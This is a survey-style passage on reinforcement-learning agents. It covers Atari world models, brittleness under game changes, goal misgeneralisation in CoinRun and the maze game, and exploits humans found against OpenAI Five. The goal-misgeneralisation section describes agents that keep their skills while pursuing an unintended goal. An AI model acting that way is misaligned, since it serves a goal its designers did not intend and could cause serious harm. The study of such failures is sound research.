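The agents in the table below start from random parameters and learn their models from about two hours of play per game. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EASimulus, made by training an existing agent, Simulus, to predict which parts of the screen will change. The figures for DreamerV3 and Simulus come from reruns in the same paper. SimPLe (2019) was the first agent to do well on this benchmark by practising in predicted video.

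| Agent | Use of the model | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | practice | 0.443 | 0.144 | not given |
| DreamerV3 | practice | 1.150 | 0.575 | 0.521 |
| DIAMOND | practice | 1.459 | 0.373 | 0.641 |
| Simulus | practice | 1.609 | 0.737 | 0.913 |
| EASimulus | practice | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 |
| EfficientZero | search | 1.943 | 1.090 | not given |
| EfficientZero V2 | search | 2.428 | 1.286 | not given |

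The published mean and median for EfficientZero V2 don't match its scores for individual games, which give about 2.68 and 1.23. The same calculation reproduces BBF's published mean exactly, so the mistake is probably in Wang and colleagues' table. EfficientZero V2 still ranks above BBF, scoring higher in 16 of the 26 games and beating the human reference in 15, against 12 for BBF. Wang and colleagues also say that it uses a smaller network and fewer updates per step than BBF.

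Peng and colleagues call EASimulus the first model-based agent with an IQM above the human level, but they left search methods out of their comparison. EfficientZero V2, which uses search, has an IQM of about 1.26 when calculated from its average score in each game. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) also claims a record IQM, for another agent based on Simulus.

Small differences between scores in different papers mean little, because even the same agent's score varies. DreamerV3's average score is 0.97 in Mete and colleagues' tests, 1.120 in Wang and colleagues' table and 1.150 in Peng and colleagues' rerun.

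A learned model doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues compared agents on 20 simulated control tasks in which the agent receives joint positions and speeds instead of images. With 50,000 to 100,000 steps of experience, the model-free agent SAC averaged 552 points out of 1,000, while the model-based agents DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 averaged 517 and 723.

So far, sharing a model between games has saved parameters more than experience. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one agent on all 26 Atari games. The agent had half as many parameters as 26 separate copies of STORM, but its mean score was slightly lower, at 1.104 against 1.142. If learning one game made the others easier to learn, the shared agent should have scored higher than the separate ones.

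### Could replay do the same job?

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, questioned whether models were responsible for such gains. Suppose an agent has a perfect model of everything it has seen, and uses it only to generate single steps from states it has visited, with the actions it took there. The model then returns exactly the steps that are already in the replay buffer. An imperfect model returns worse ones. An agent that uses its model in this way should therefore learn no faster than one that replays its stored experience equally often.

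Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested this in a small maze, where a Q-learner with replay and one with a learned model improved about equally as the number of updates per step increased. They then turned to Atari, where SimPLe had appeared far more sample-efficient than Rainbow, a strong model-free agent. Rainbow's usual settings are meant for plentiful data, and when they let it make more use of each step, it overtook SimPLe with less experience and less computation. This retuned agent, listed as DER in the previous section, had a median of 0.191 against SimPLe's 0.144. The result depends somewhat on the measure. OTRainbow, a similar retuning by another researcher, also beat SimPLe on the median (0.204), but its mean was much lower, at 0.264 against SimPLe's 0.443.

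The argument covers only one use of a model, and van Hasselt and colleagues named others that replay can't imitate. An agent can use a model to plan forward from a situation it has never met, which its replay buffer can't contain. In a maze with four rooms, agents that searched further ahead before acting needed fewer steps to complete 100 episodes. Model errors may also do less harm in planning than in training. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, for example, the agent walks there, finds a wall and corrects the model.

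Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero as the answer to doubts about whether models help when the input is an image. It fits van Hasselt and colleagues' argument well, because it searches from the current state and re-evaluates old data with its current policy. However, its results don't show that search alone explains its performance. SPR, which predicts future states but doesn't search, had a median score of 0.415. EfficientZero, which does search, had 0.340 when its model was trained without next-state prediction and 1.090 with it. These agents differ in other ways too, and BBF later reached 0.917 with prediction and no search. Much of what a model saves in Atari may therefore come from training the network to predict rather than from how the agent uses the predictions.

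### How model errors grow

When an agent imagines several steps in a row, it feeds each prediction back into the model, so errors accumulate. Suppose the model misplaces a ball by 0.1 pixels at every step, and the game's dynamics magnify any existing error by a factor L per step. After n steps, the error is:

0.1 × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

If each step adds 0.1 pixels of error and multiplies the existing error by L = 1.2, the total is 0.7 pixels after five steps and 8.7 after 16, which could turn a hit into a miss. Without magnification, the error after 16 steps would be 1.6 pixels. Agents therefore keep their imagined sequences short and use a value estimate for the rewards beyond them. Wang and colleagues suspect that even DreamerV3's sequences are too long.

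Errors in the model can also destabilise learning. In the two-state example from the previous section, each update on the first state multiplied the error by 1.098, and only updates on the second state reduced it. If the model invented the second state, the agent never visits it and never makes those corrections. After 100 updates on the first state, the error is about 11,500 times its original size. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe this danger and suggest imagining backwards instead, from a real state to what might have preceded it. A mistake then changes the value of a fictional state, which does less harm. In their four-room maze, the agent learned faster this way than by imagining forwards, though the forward method later caught up in the version without random moves.

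Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested how good successful agents' world models are. They trained five world-model agents, froze each agent's final model, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. Each new policy then played real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | Policy trained in the frozen model |
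|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The models produced consistent-looking games when the agents' own policies chose the actions, but when an unrelated policy chose them, balls vanished, reversed in mid-air or passed through paddles. Lu and colleagues repeated the frozen-model test on all 26 Atari games for four of the agents, and the new policies scored lower in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent. They used only one training run per agent, but the differences are large.

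One possible explanation is that each model is accurate only near the situations its own policy visits, and stays useful because new experience keeps correcting it. The model would then mainly add variations to recent data, which is close to van Hasselt and colleagues' view of it as a kind of replay. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but Simulus didn't, so the explanation can't be complete.

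Small objects are another source of error, because a ball covers so few pixels that a model can omit it and still predict most of the screen correctly. When Lu and colleagues gave the ball's pixels extra weight in training, policies trained in the frozen models improved by 6 to 12 points for four of the five agents, though they still lost on average. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) found a similar weakness in DreamerV3, whose model failed to reproduce diamonds and arrows in the survival game Crafter. Their agent, EMERALD, has a more detailed model and was the first to outscore human experts at the game, with 58.1% after 10 million steps.

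### Do models help when the environment changes?

At the fork in the first section, the planner switched rooms immediately because somebody had told it about the change. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether deep model-based agents can adapt to a change from their own experience. The agent first learns a task with two goals that give different rewards. The researchers then lower the larger reward and let the agent explore only near that goal. An agent that plans well should then head for the other goal from anywhere. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two predecessors of DreamerV3, adapted poorly, and earlier work had found the same for MuZero. A simpler agent with a linear model did adapt, so the failure comes from how the deep agents learn and use their models. One difficulty is that their replay buffers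 still contain the old rewards, but deleting the old data makes the network forget the rest of the environment.

Peng and colleagues trained agents on simulated control tasks with fixed visuals, then tested them with changed colours or with video in place of the background. Their modified version of DreamerV3, which also learns to predict where the image will change, averaged about 45% more points than the original. It also outperformed SADA, a method designed for this test that trains on altered copies of each image. Both versions of DreamerV3 have a world model, so a world model alone wasn't enough. The improvement came from what the model had learned to predict, presumably because movement matters for control and colour usually doesn't.

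Entirely new games are harder still. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested agents that learn a world model as they play, allowing them 1,000 actions in each of 25 games they hadn't seen before. Adding the world model to an exploration program raised the score by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which is based on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

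## Failures when the game is changed

Model-free agents often adapt poorly when a game changes, as do many of the agents with learned models in the previous section. An agent that plays Breakout well can lose nearly all of its score when the ball and paddle change colour, while people play about as well as before. This is partly because the agent's reward depends only on what it does in the situations it meets, so training doesn't determine how it behaves in others.

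### Situations that training never scores

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, use a quantity d(s), the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is then an average over the states that the policy itself visits:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) Σ π(a | s) r(s, a)

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. If the policy never reaches a state, d(s) is 0 there, and the state adds nothing to the total whatever the policy would do in it. Changing the action probabilities in that state doesn't affect d for other states either, because the agent never uses them. Two policies that agree in every visited state therefore have the same return even if they differ everywhere else, so maximizing the return gives no basis for choosing between them.

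Rare states have almost as little influence. If the agent spends one step in 100,000 in some state, a mistake that loses 1 point there lowers its average reward per step by 0.00001. The agent would need a huge number of games to distinguish that drop from the noise described earlier.

An agent's skill also affects which states it rarely encounters. As a Pong agent improves, it stops getting into bad positions, so it no longer practises recovering from them. Random exploration adds some variety. The agent also encountered more varied states early in training, when it played worse, but later updates can overwrite what the network learned then. An opponent that searches for weaknesses can deliberately steer the agent into these rare states.

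When values are stored in a table, an unvisited state keeps its initial values, but a neural network shares its parameters between states, so each update also changes what the agent would do on screens it has never seen. The agent won't necessarily fail in a new situation, because networks often respond to similar screens in similar ways, but the reward does nothing to prevent failure there.

The problem also affects world models. They too learn from the states that the agent visits, which may partly explain their failures in Lu and colleagues' tests.

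### Not knowing which task it is

Training in more situations helps, but an agent trained in a limited number of them can't be sure how a new one works. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the otters' enclosure. With enough practice, the robot reads the maps of all its training zoos perfectly. Peeking is then the worse strategy in all of them, so training removes it. But if the robot can read only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek in a new zoo.

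The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read every new one, which has the same effect as hiding part of the information. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Each episode takes place in one of the environments that fit the training data, and the agent doesn't know which. The best policy may take actions that would be wrong in every one of those environments if the agent knew which it was in.

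They demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names its category. A correct answer ends the episode, while a wrong one costs 1 point and the agent has to guess again. Suppose that for a new picture the agent is 90% sure of one label and gives the other 10% to a second label, that these probabilities are accurate, and that the episode stops after 100 guesses. The average number of wrong guesses depends on the strategy:

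| Strategy | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always give the likelier label | 10 |
| Pick labels at random with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 |
| Pick labels at random with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Try the likelier label, then the other | 0.1 |

The third strategy is best for an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses. It picks labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, which gives the less likely label more of a chance.

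Ghosh and colleagues' DQN agent learned the first strategy. By the end of training it could label its training pictures correctly, so its score no longer depended on what it did after a wrong answer. On new pictures, it did worse than two modified versions of itself, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that tried the labels in order of likelihood, although all three scored the same on the training pictures.

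How random a policy should be depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation. Adding randomness without accounting for this, as a standard entropy bonus does, isn't a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each policy for departing from the group's combined policy. They compared this method, LEEP, with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on four games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three of the games and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below the score of its initial random policy.

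The researchers acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent all the environments the agent might be in. Their argument also applies to a planner that treats its one learned model as certain, since it would repeat a wrong guess too. An agent with memory could learn to try something else, but only if its training includes situations where it is still unsure.

### Reading the ball from the opponent's paddle

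In Atari Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The paddle's height is therefore usually close to the ball's, and an agent can use either height to decide where to move. A cue like the opponent's paddle is called a shortcut because it predicts the right action in training but doesn't determine which action is right.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) separated the two cues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The source code of Atari games isn't public, so they altered the game by overwriting values in its memory as it ran. Their program held the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball travelled towards the agent, and let it move again once the agent had returned the ball. The opponent should therefore be no harder to beat.

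Without further training, DQN's Pong score fell from 19 to −15 in the altered game, and PPO's fell from 18 to −15. Three other Q-learning agents also ended between −13 and −18. Random play scores about −20.6 in Pong, almost the lowest possible score. Only IMPALA, an actor-critic agent trained on many machines at once, kept most of its skill, falling from 9 to 6.

Inspecting the networks would not have revealed this weakness. Importance maps show which parts of the screen most affect an agent's choices, and in Pong they highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be playing sensibly. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the altered games, also argues that researchers have to change the game to detect such problems.

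The test shows that most of these agents depend on the opponent's paddle, but not exactly how they use it. A motionless paddle also creates combinations of ball and paddle positions that rarely occur in normal play, and the network might respond badly to those even if it doesn't work out the ball's height from the paddle.

### Easier versions of Atari games

*Schema Networks* (2017) used altered versions of Breakout to compare A3C, a model-free actor-critic agent, with a program that learns causal rules about the game and uses them to pursue rewards. After training on standard Breakout, A3C did worse than the program in every variation, including one with a wall in the middle. The scoring favoured A3C, since its results were averaged over the best two of five training runs and the program's over all five. But A3C had trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual number for Atari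 games.

A lower score on a changed game may only mean that the game has become harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked mainly for changes that people would find easier, or at least no harder. Their collection, also called HackAtari, has grown from 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They tested agents on 32 of these variations, covering 17 games. (The paper's text also gives the number as 30.)

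The six deep agents were DQN, three later versions of it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA. Each had trained on the original game for 200 million frames and then played 30 episodes of each variation without further training. C51 was available for only 12 of the games.

For the human comparison, the researchers recruited people online and assigned each person one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, participants played the original game for 15 minutes and then one variation for another 15. The final analysis includes 128 people. The table gives original and variation scores for some of these games.

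| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite: ice floes are lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
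| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields are 3 pixels further right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| StarGunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. The Bank Heist variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, but it also raises the reward for robbing a bank. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the others generally lost more.

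These losses are measured relative to random play. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 when the researchers moved the pins, but random play scores 90 in that version, so the result counts as a loss.

Some tiny changes to the games had large effects. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by a single pixel reduced DQN's performance by about 70%. After River Raid was recoloured, all five agents tested scored below random play, although each had scored over 11,000 in the original colours. When all the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway were stopped, C51 and MDQN went from over 30 crossings to almost none, while IMPALA did as well as before. Perhaps the agents that failed had learned to react to moving traffic and had no useful response to a car that stayed in the way.

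The agents sometimes did better when a game was made easier. In StarGunner, four of the six scored higher when the flying enemies stood still, and IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000.

### How fair the comparison with people is

People always played the variation last, after 25 to 30 minutes of the original game, and they could keep learning while they played it. The agents' networks were frozen, so their results are zero-shot, while the human results include some learning on the variation. Letting the agents also train on the variation for 15 minutes would have been a closer comparison, although the earlier sample-efficiency results suggest that most of them would have learned little in that time.

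Only about eight or nine people played each game, and their scores varied widely. In Pong and Breakout, the uncertainty ranges for the original game and the variation overlap heavily, so people may not have improved in those games. But even unchanged human scores would contrast with the collapse in the agents' scores.

A large drop in score also doesn't always leave an agent worse than a person. Most of the study's participants were beginners, and DQN's score of −15 in the altered Pong is the same as their average in the original game. According to the study's figures, IMPALA outscored the participants in 12 of the 15 original games and 5 of the 15 variations.

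Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. The colour changes and the Pong test support this better than some of the other variations do. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. The agents concentrated on punching monkeys, which worked well in the original game. Removing the monkeys took away their main source of reward, and they had apparently not learned to use the others. The agents failed to adapt, but they had not been punching monkeys for the wrong reason. Similarly, the River Raid variation in the human study stops the player from shooting except at unavoidable obstacles, so it disables something the agents had learned to do.

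It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its correction for off-policy data, varied data collection, smoother updates and larger network may have helped. However, they describe PPO as using the same small network as DQN in the main text, but a network like IMPALA's in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the larger network alone can't explain the difference, because PPO failed in many games where IMPALA did well.

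The researchers also note that Atari games look nothing like realistic environments, that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, and that future agents could become tuned to these particular changes. None of the six deep agents has a learned model of the game, so the study can't show how much of their brittleness comes from being model-free.

### Objects instead of pixels

An agent can also receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO. One kind, SCoBots, chooses its actions with a decision tree based on the objects' properties. It lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 variations.

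As expected, these agents coped well with new colours. In Boxing with a red player, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, while an agent that saw only the outlines of objects stayed at about 96. More surprisingly, two agents that received masked images scored 12 against the motionless opponent in Pong, although they could still see its paddle. They may have relied less on the paddle because their input was simpler. But they had also trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million, and might have come to depend on the paddle more with further training.

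Knowing the objects helped much less when the rules changed. All of these agents scored zero in Kangaroo without the monkeys. Two of the six scored under 40 in the original Breakout, where ordinary PPO scored 391, so their scores also had less room to fall. Somebody also has to write or train a program that finds the objects in each game.

### Why agents pick up different cues

Agents that reach similar scores can depend on different parts of the screen. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: two policy-gradient methods (PPO and A2C) and two Q-learning methods with replay (DQN and QR-DQN). They then added up the importance-map values for each object in the game.

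In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total importance in the Q-learning agents and about 20% in the policy-gradient agents. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the Q-learning agents lost almost all of their score, while the policy-gradient agents played as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks had little effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN (Q-learning) and PPO (policy-gradient) had reached similar scores in training, so those scores alone would not have revealed the difference in how they responded to the colour change.

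Beylier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the replay buffer. If they are right, replay can make an agent more brittle as well as more sample-efficient. However, the algorithms also differed in other settings, and the researchers tested a visual change in only one Atari game, Breakout.

The HackAtari results don't fully agree. With all the bricks turned red, Blüml and colleagues' DQN scored about the same (144 compared with 123), but i-DQN's score fell from 259 to 103. The two studies trained their agents separately and may have used different colours, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

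An agent can also respond to things that have no connection with its reward. Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with a second ball that gave no reward. After training, the agents still gave this ball some weight, and they sometimes hit it instead of the rewarded ball in tests where they could reach only one.

In another experiment, a simulated arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a display. Agents trained with buttons in fixed places relied mostly on their sense of the arm's position and hardly on the sight of the buttons. A second group, trained with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres, relied more on the image of the buttons. Moving the buttons also made the task much harder, and the average score was −4.5 instead of 76.4. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had overfitted to the fixed positions. This is plausible, but moving the buttons for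 agents trained with fixed ones would test it directly.

### A surviving skill with the wrong aim

In Boxing with a recoloured player, the agents lose the ability to play. In other tests, agents still play skilfully but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind of failure a failure of capability generalisation and the second goal misgeneralisation.

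The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

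The agent was correctly rewarded for getting the coin, not for reaching the end of the level. But "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour in every training level, so both earn the same return. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training method. Using a model wouldn't resolve this ambiguity either, because a model trained on the same levels could just as well predict the reward from the end wall as from the coin.

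When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents went past it much less often. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of levels missed fewer of them than an agent that could not see the coin, so they may not have ignored it completely. Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agent beat a baseline by 3.63%. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

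*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment with the same result. It also reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Agents in a maze game needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Spreading the cheese over a larger area around the corner during training helped, but the agents still favoured the corner until the area was quite large.

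*CoinRun* also describes a method called ACE, which kept learning in the levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. The paper reports that ACE learned to go for the coin. Unlike the zero-shot tests, this one lets the agent use the new levels to discover that the coin and the end of the level are separate.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the value function and the policy of their actor-critic agent separately. The value function gave high values near the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right and went through in all 114 cases, even though the value was highest just before the wall. So the policy had learned to move right while the value function had learned to give high values near the wall, despite the policy having been trained on the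 value function's estimates. Correcting the value function might therefore not be enough to correct the behaviour.

In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Unlike the coin's position, the keys never perfectly predicted the reward, but the agent encountered them more often.

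Sometimes an agent's training doesn't make clear what it should do when the game changes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned colour rather than shape. A person with the same training might not know which to choose either.

Describing these agents as having goals is partly an interpretation, since "go right" could be a simple habit instead of an aim. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether an agent's behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly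 becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge from the agent's behaviour.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but one that keeps them while pursuing the wrong goal can use them to bring about much worse outcomes.

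## Failures against unfamiliar opponents

An agent can also fail when only the opponent's style of play changes. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar practised mostly against copies of themselves and related agents. People beat both systems, partly by playing in ways that these training opponents rarely did. Programs trained to search for such weaknesses have since found them even in Go programs that plan ahead.

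### What self-play leaves out

The situations an agent encounters in training depend on its opponents as well as its own policy. If no player in training attacks with invisible units, the agent never practises defending against them.

The agent may also learn habits that work only against its copies. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a version of its early one-against-one bot that baited its opponent by losing a lot of health at the start of each game. Its copies had learned to attack a weakened enemy, which left them open to a counter-attack. With more self-play, the copies learned not to take the bait. A person who did not take it would presumably have gained an advantage from the bot's lost health.

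In theory, an agent doesn't need to train against every opponent to be hard to beat. Dota and StarCraft are zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. If the game is even, nobody can beat that strategy more than half the time. So when people find a way to beat an agent reliably, its training has not reached an equilibrium.

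Self-play doesn't always approach a strategy that no opponent can reliably beat. Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock. Its next version learns to always play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the one before, but whichever version the training ends on will lose every game to one of the others. Vinyals and colleagues warn of the same problem in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A.

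One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past versions equally often. However, the agent then spends many games on opponents it already beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose opponents with a probability proportional to:

(1 − x)ᵖ

Here x is the agent's win rate against that opponent, and p controls how strongly training favours the hardest ones. Suppose a league contains 99 players that the agent beats 90% of the time and one that it beats 10% of the time. The agent meets the difficult player in 1% of its games with equal sampling, and in 45% with p = 2.

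In the simplified one-map test described earlier, the researchers compared several ways of choosing opponents. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
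| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained by pure self-play had almost the highest rating, but it typically lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version, a weakness the rating didn't reflect. Training against past versions makes an agent less likely to forget how to beat them, but it can't prepare the agent for a strategy that none of them tried.

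### The one-against-one Dota bot

One of the first agents in OpenAI's Dota project learned to attack a scripted enemy while retreating from it, but did badly against people. Jonathan Raiman, an OpenAI researcher, told Synced (2018) that people took different paths from those the agent had trained against. The team fixed this by adding random variation to the training games.

By August 2017, OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot was beating leading professionals, including Artour "Arteezy" Babaev by 10–0. It lost a game to another professional, Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand (an item that restores health) unusually early. The bot had trained only with a few dozen sets of items chosen by the developers. None included an early wand, so self-play could not have produced one. The developers then added this item order to the training sets.

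OpenAI then let visitors to The International try to beat the bot by any means. In this format, a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. Visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of winning strategy. Some lured the bot's minor units into chasing them around the map while its tower wore down. Others bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot and used the speed for an early kill. A few strong players killed it at the start by landing several difficult attacks in quick succession, which is closer to outplaying the bot than to exploiting a blind spot.

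One professional who lost to the bot had called it unbeatable. The professionals had played only a few games each, while the visitors could try many odd ideas and copy whatever worked.

### The losses of August 2018

OpenAI Five, the team version, won two of three games against a strong team in early August 2018. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* noted that it handled invisibility poorly. Several times, the human players turned invisible and left a fight with little resistance. OpenAI Five also put its wards, which reveal parts of the map, in awkward places.

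In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, one to paiN Gaming in about 51 minutes and the other to a team of Chinese stars in 45. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

The opponents were much better than in the earlier games, and this time a third party had chosen the heroes. Previously, each hero had its own indestructible courier to deliver items, and the constant supply of healing items let the agent attack without pause. Under the new rule, the whole team shared one courier that the enemy could kill, and the agent had trained this way for less than a week. OpenAI didn't think the rule change had caused the losses, but two games are too few to rule it out.

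The agent's style of play may also explain these failures. Berner and colleagues report that, early in training, it favoured large fights over gathering resources for later. If it got ahead, it often won within 20 minutes. If the opponents avoided early fights, it fell far behind, couldn't recover, and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Self-play may have encouraged this, because when both teams want to fight early, neither gets much practice at coming back against a patient opponent.

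Later versions of OpenAI Five learned to avoid fights and gather resources when behind. By April 2019, when it beat the world champions OG, the agent was winning 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, although the test used a newer edition of the game that the old version hadn't trained on. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG picked heroes to exploit the agent's supposed trouble with early ambushes and randomness, but lost anyway. The writer gwern pointed out in a forum discussion that OG never put the agent under enough pressure to show whether it still played badly when behind.

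### The Arena

One match against champions tests an agent against only a few of the ways people play. Berner and colleagues therefore opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena, to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently.

Some observers expected that human players could learn to beat OpenAI Five. Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick because so many people would try. He also quoted Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, a member of OG, who said after losing that his team would win at least one of its next five games. Sundstein thought OG would be winning "very very reliably" with 50 games.

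OpenAI Five won 7,215 (99.4%) of the 7,257 competitive games it played against 3,193 teams at one event. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. OpenAI Five's first loss came after 459 games, about six hours into the event.

The agent didn't learn from these games, because OpenAI had fixed its parameters. The players knew this and shared what they found on Reddit and Discord. In *We Will Win*, Vice quotes the Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström: "They are not learning, but we humans are." According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, teams repeated the approaches that had worked best.

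Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Vice that the winning teams built up resources gradually, exploited every weakness they could find and never took a fair fight. This resembles the patient play that had beaten the agent in 2018. Players also found that it played badly against split-pushing, in which a team attacks along several paths at once instead of gathering for one battle. A commenter in gwern's discussion had already suggested that the restricted pool of 17 heroes protected the agent from this tactic by leaving out the heroes best suited to it.

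Brockman acknowledged that some of the weaknesses were in the scripted parts. In a Reddit question-and-answer session during the event, the OpenAI developer nadipity explained that a script decided when to buy wards and healing items. The developers had trained a version that learned which items to hold in reserve, but it did no better than the script, and they removed it after problems with the training. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 42 losses involved the scripts, so the losses can't all be attributed to learned behaviour.

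### What a 99.4% win rate measures

OpenAI Five's record in public matches is good evidence that it had no weakness that ordinary players could easily exploit. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes Brockman as saying that nobody had found a simple trick like those that work against hand-written bots. The players who beat it had an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI puts 5,000 at about the 95th percentile, so some of them may have won through skill rather than by exploiting a weakness.

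The agent could also play with human team-mates without further training, although it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI had expected this to require special training. The evidence for this ability is mainly testers' impressions.

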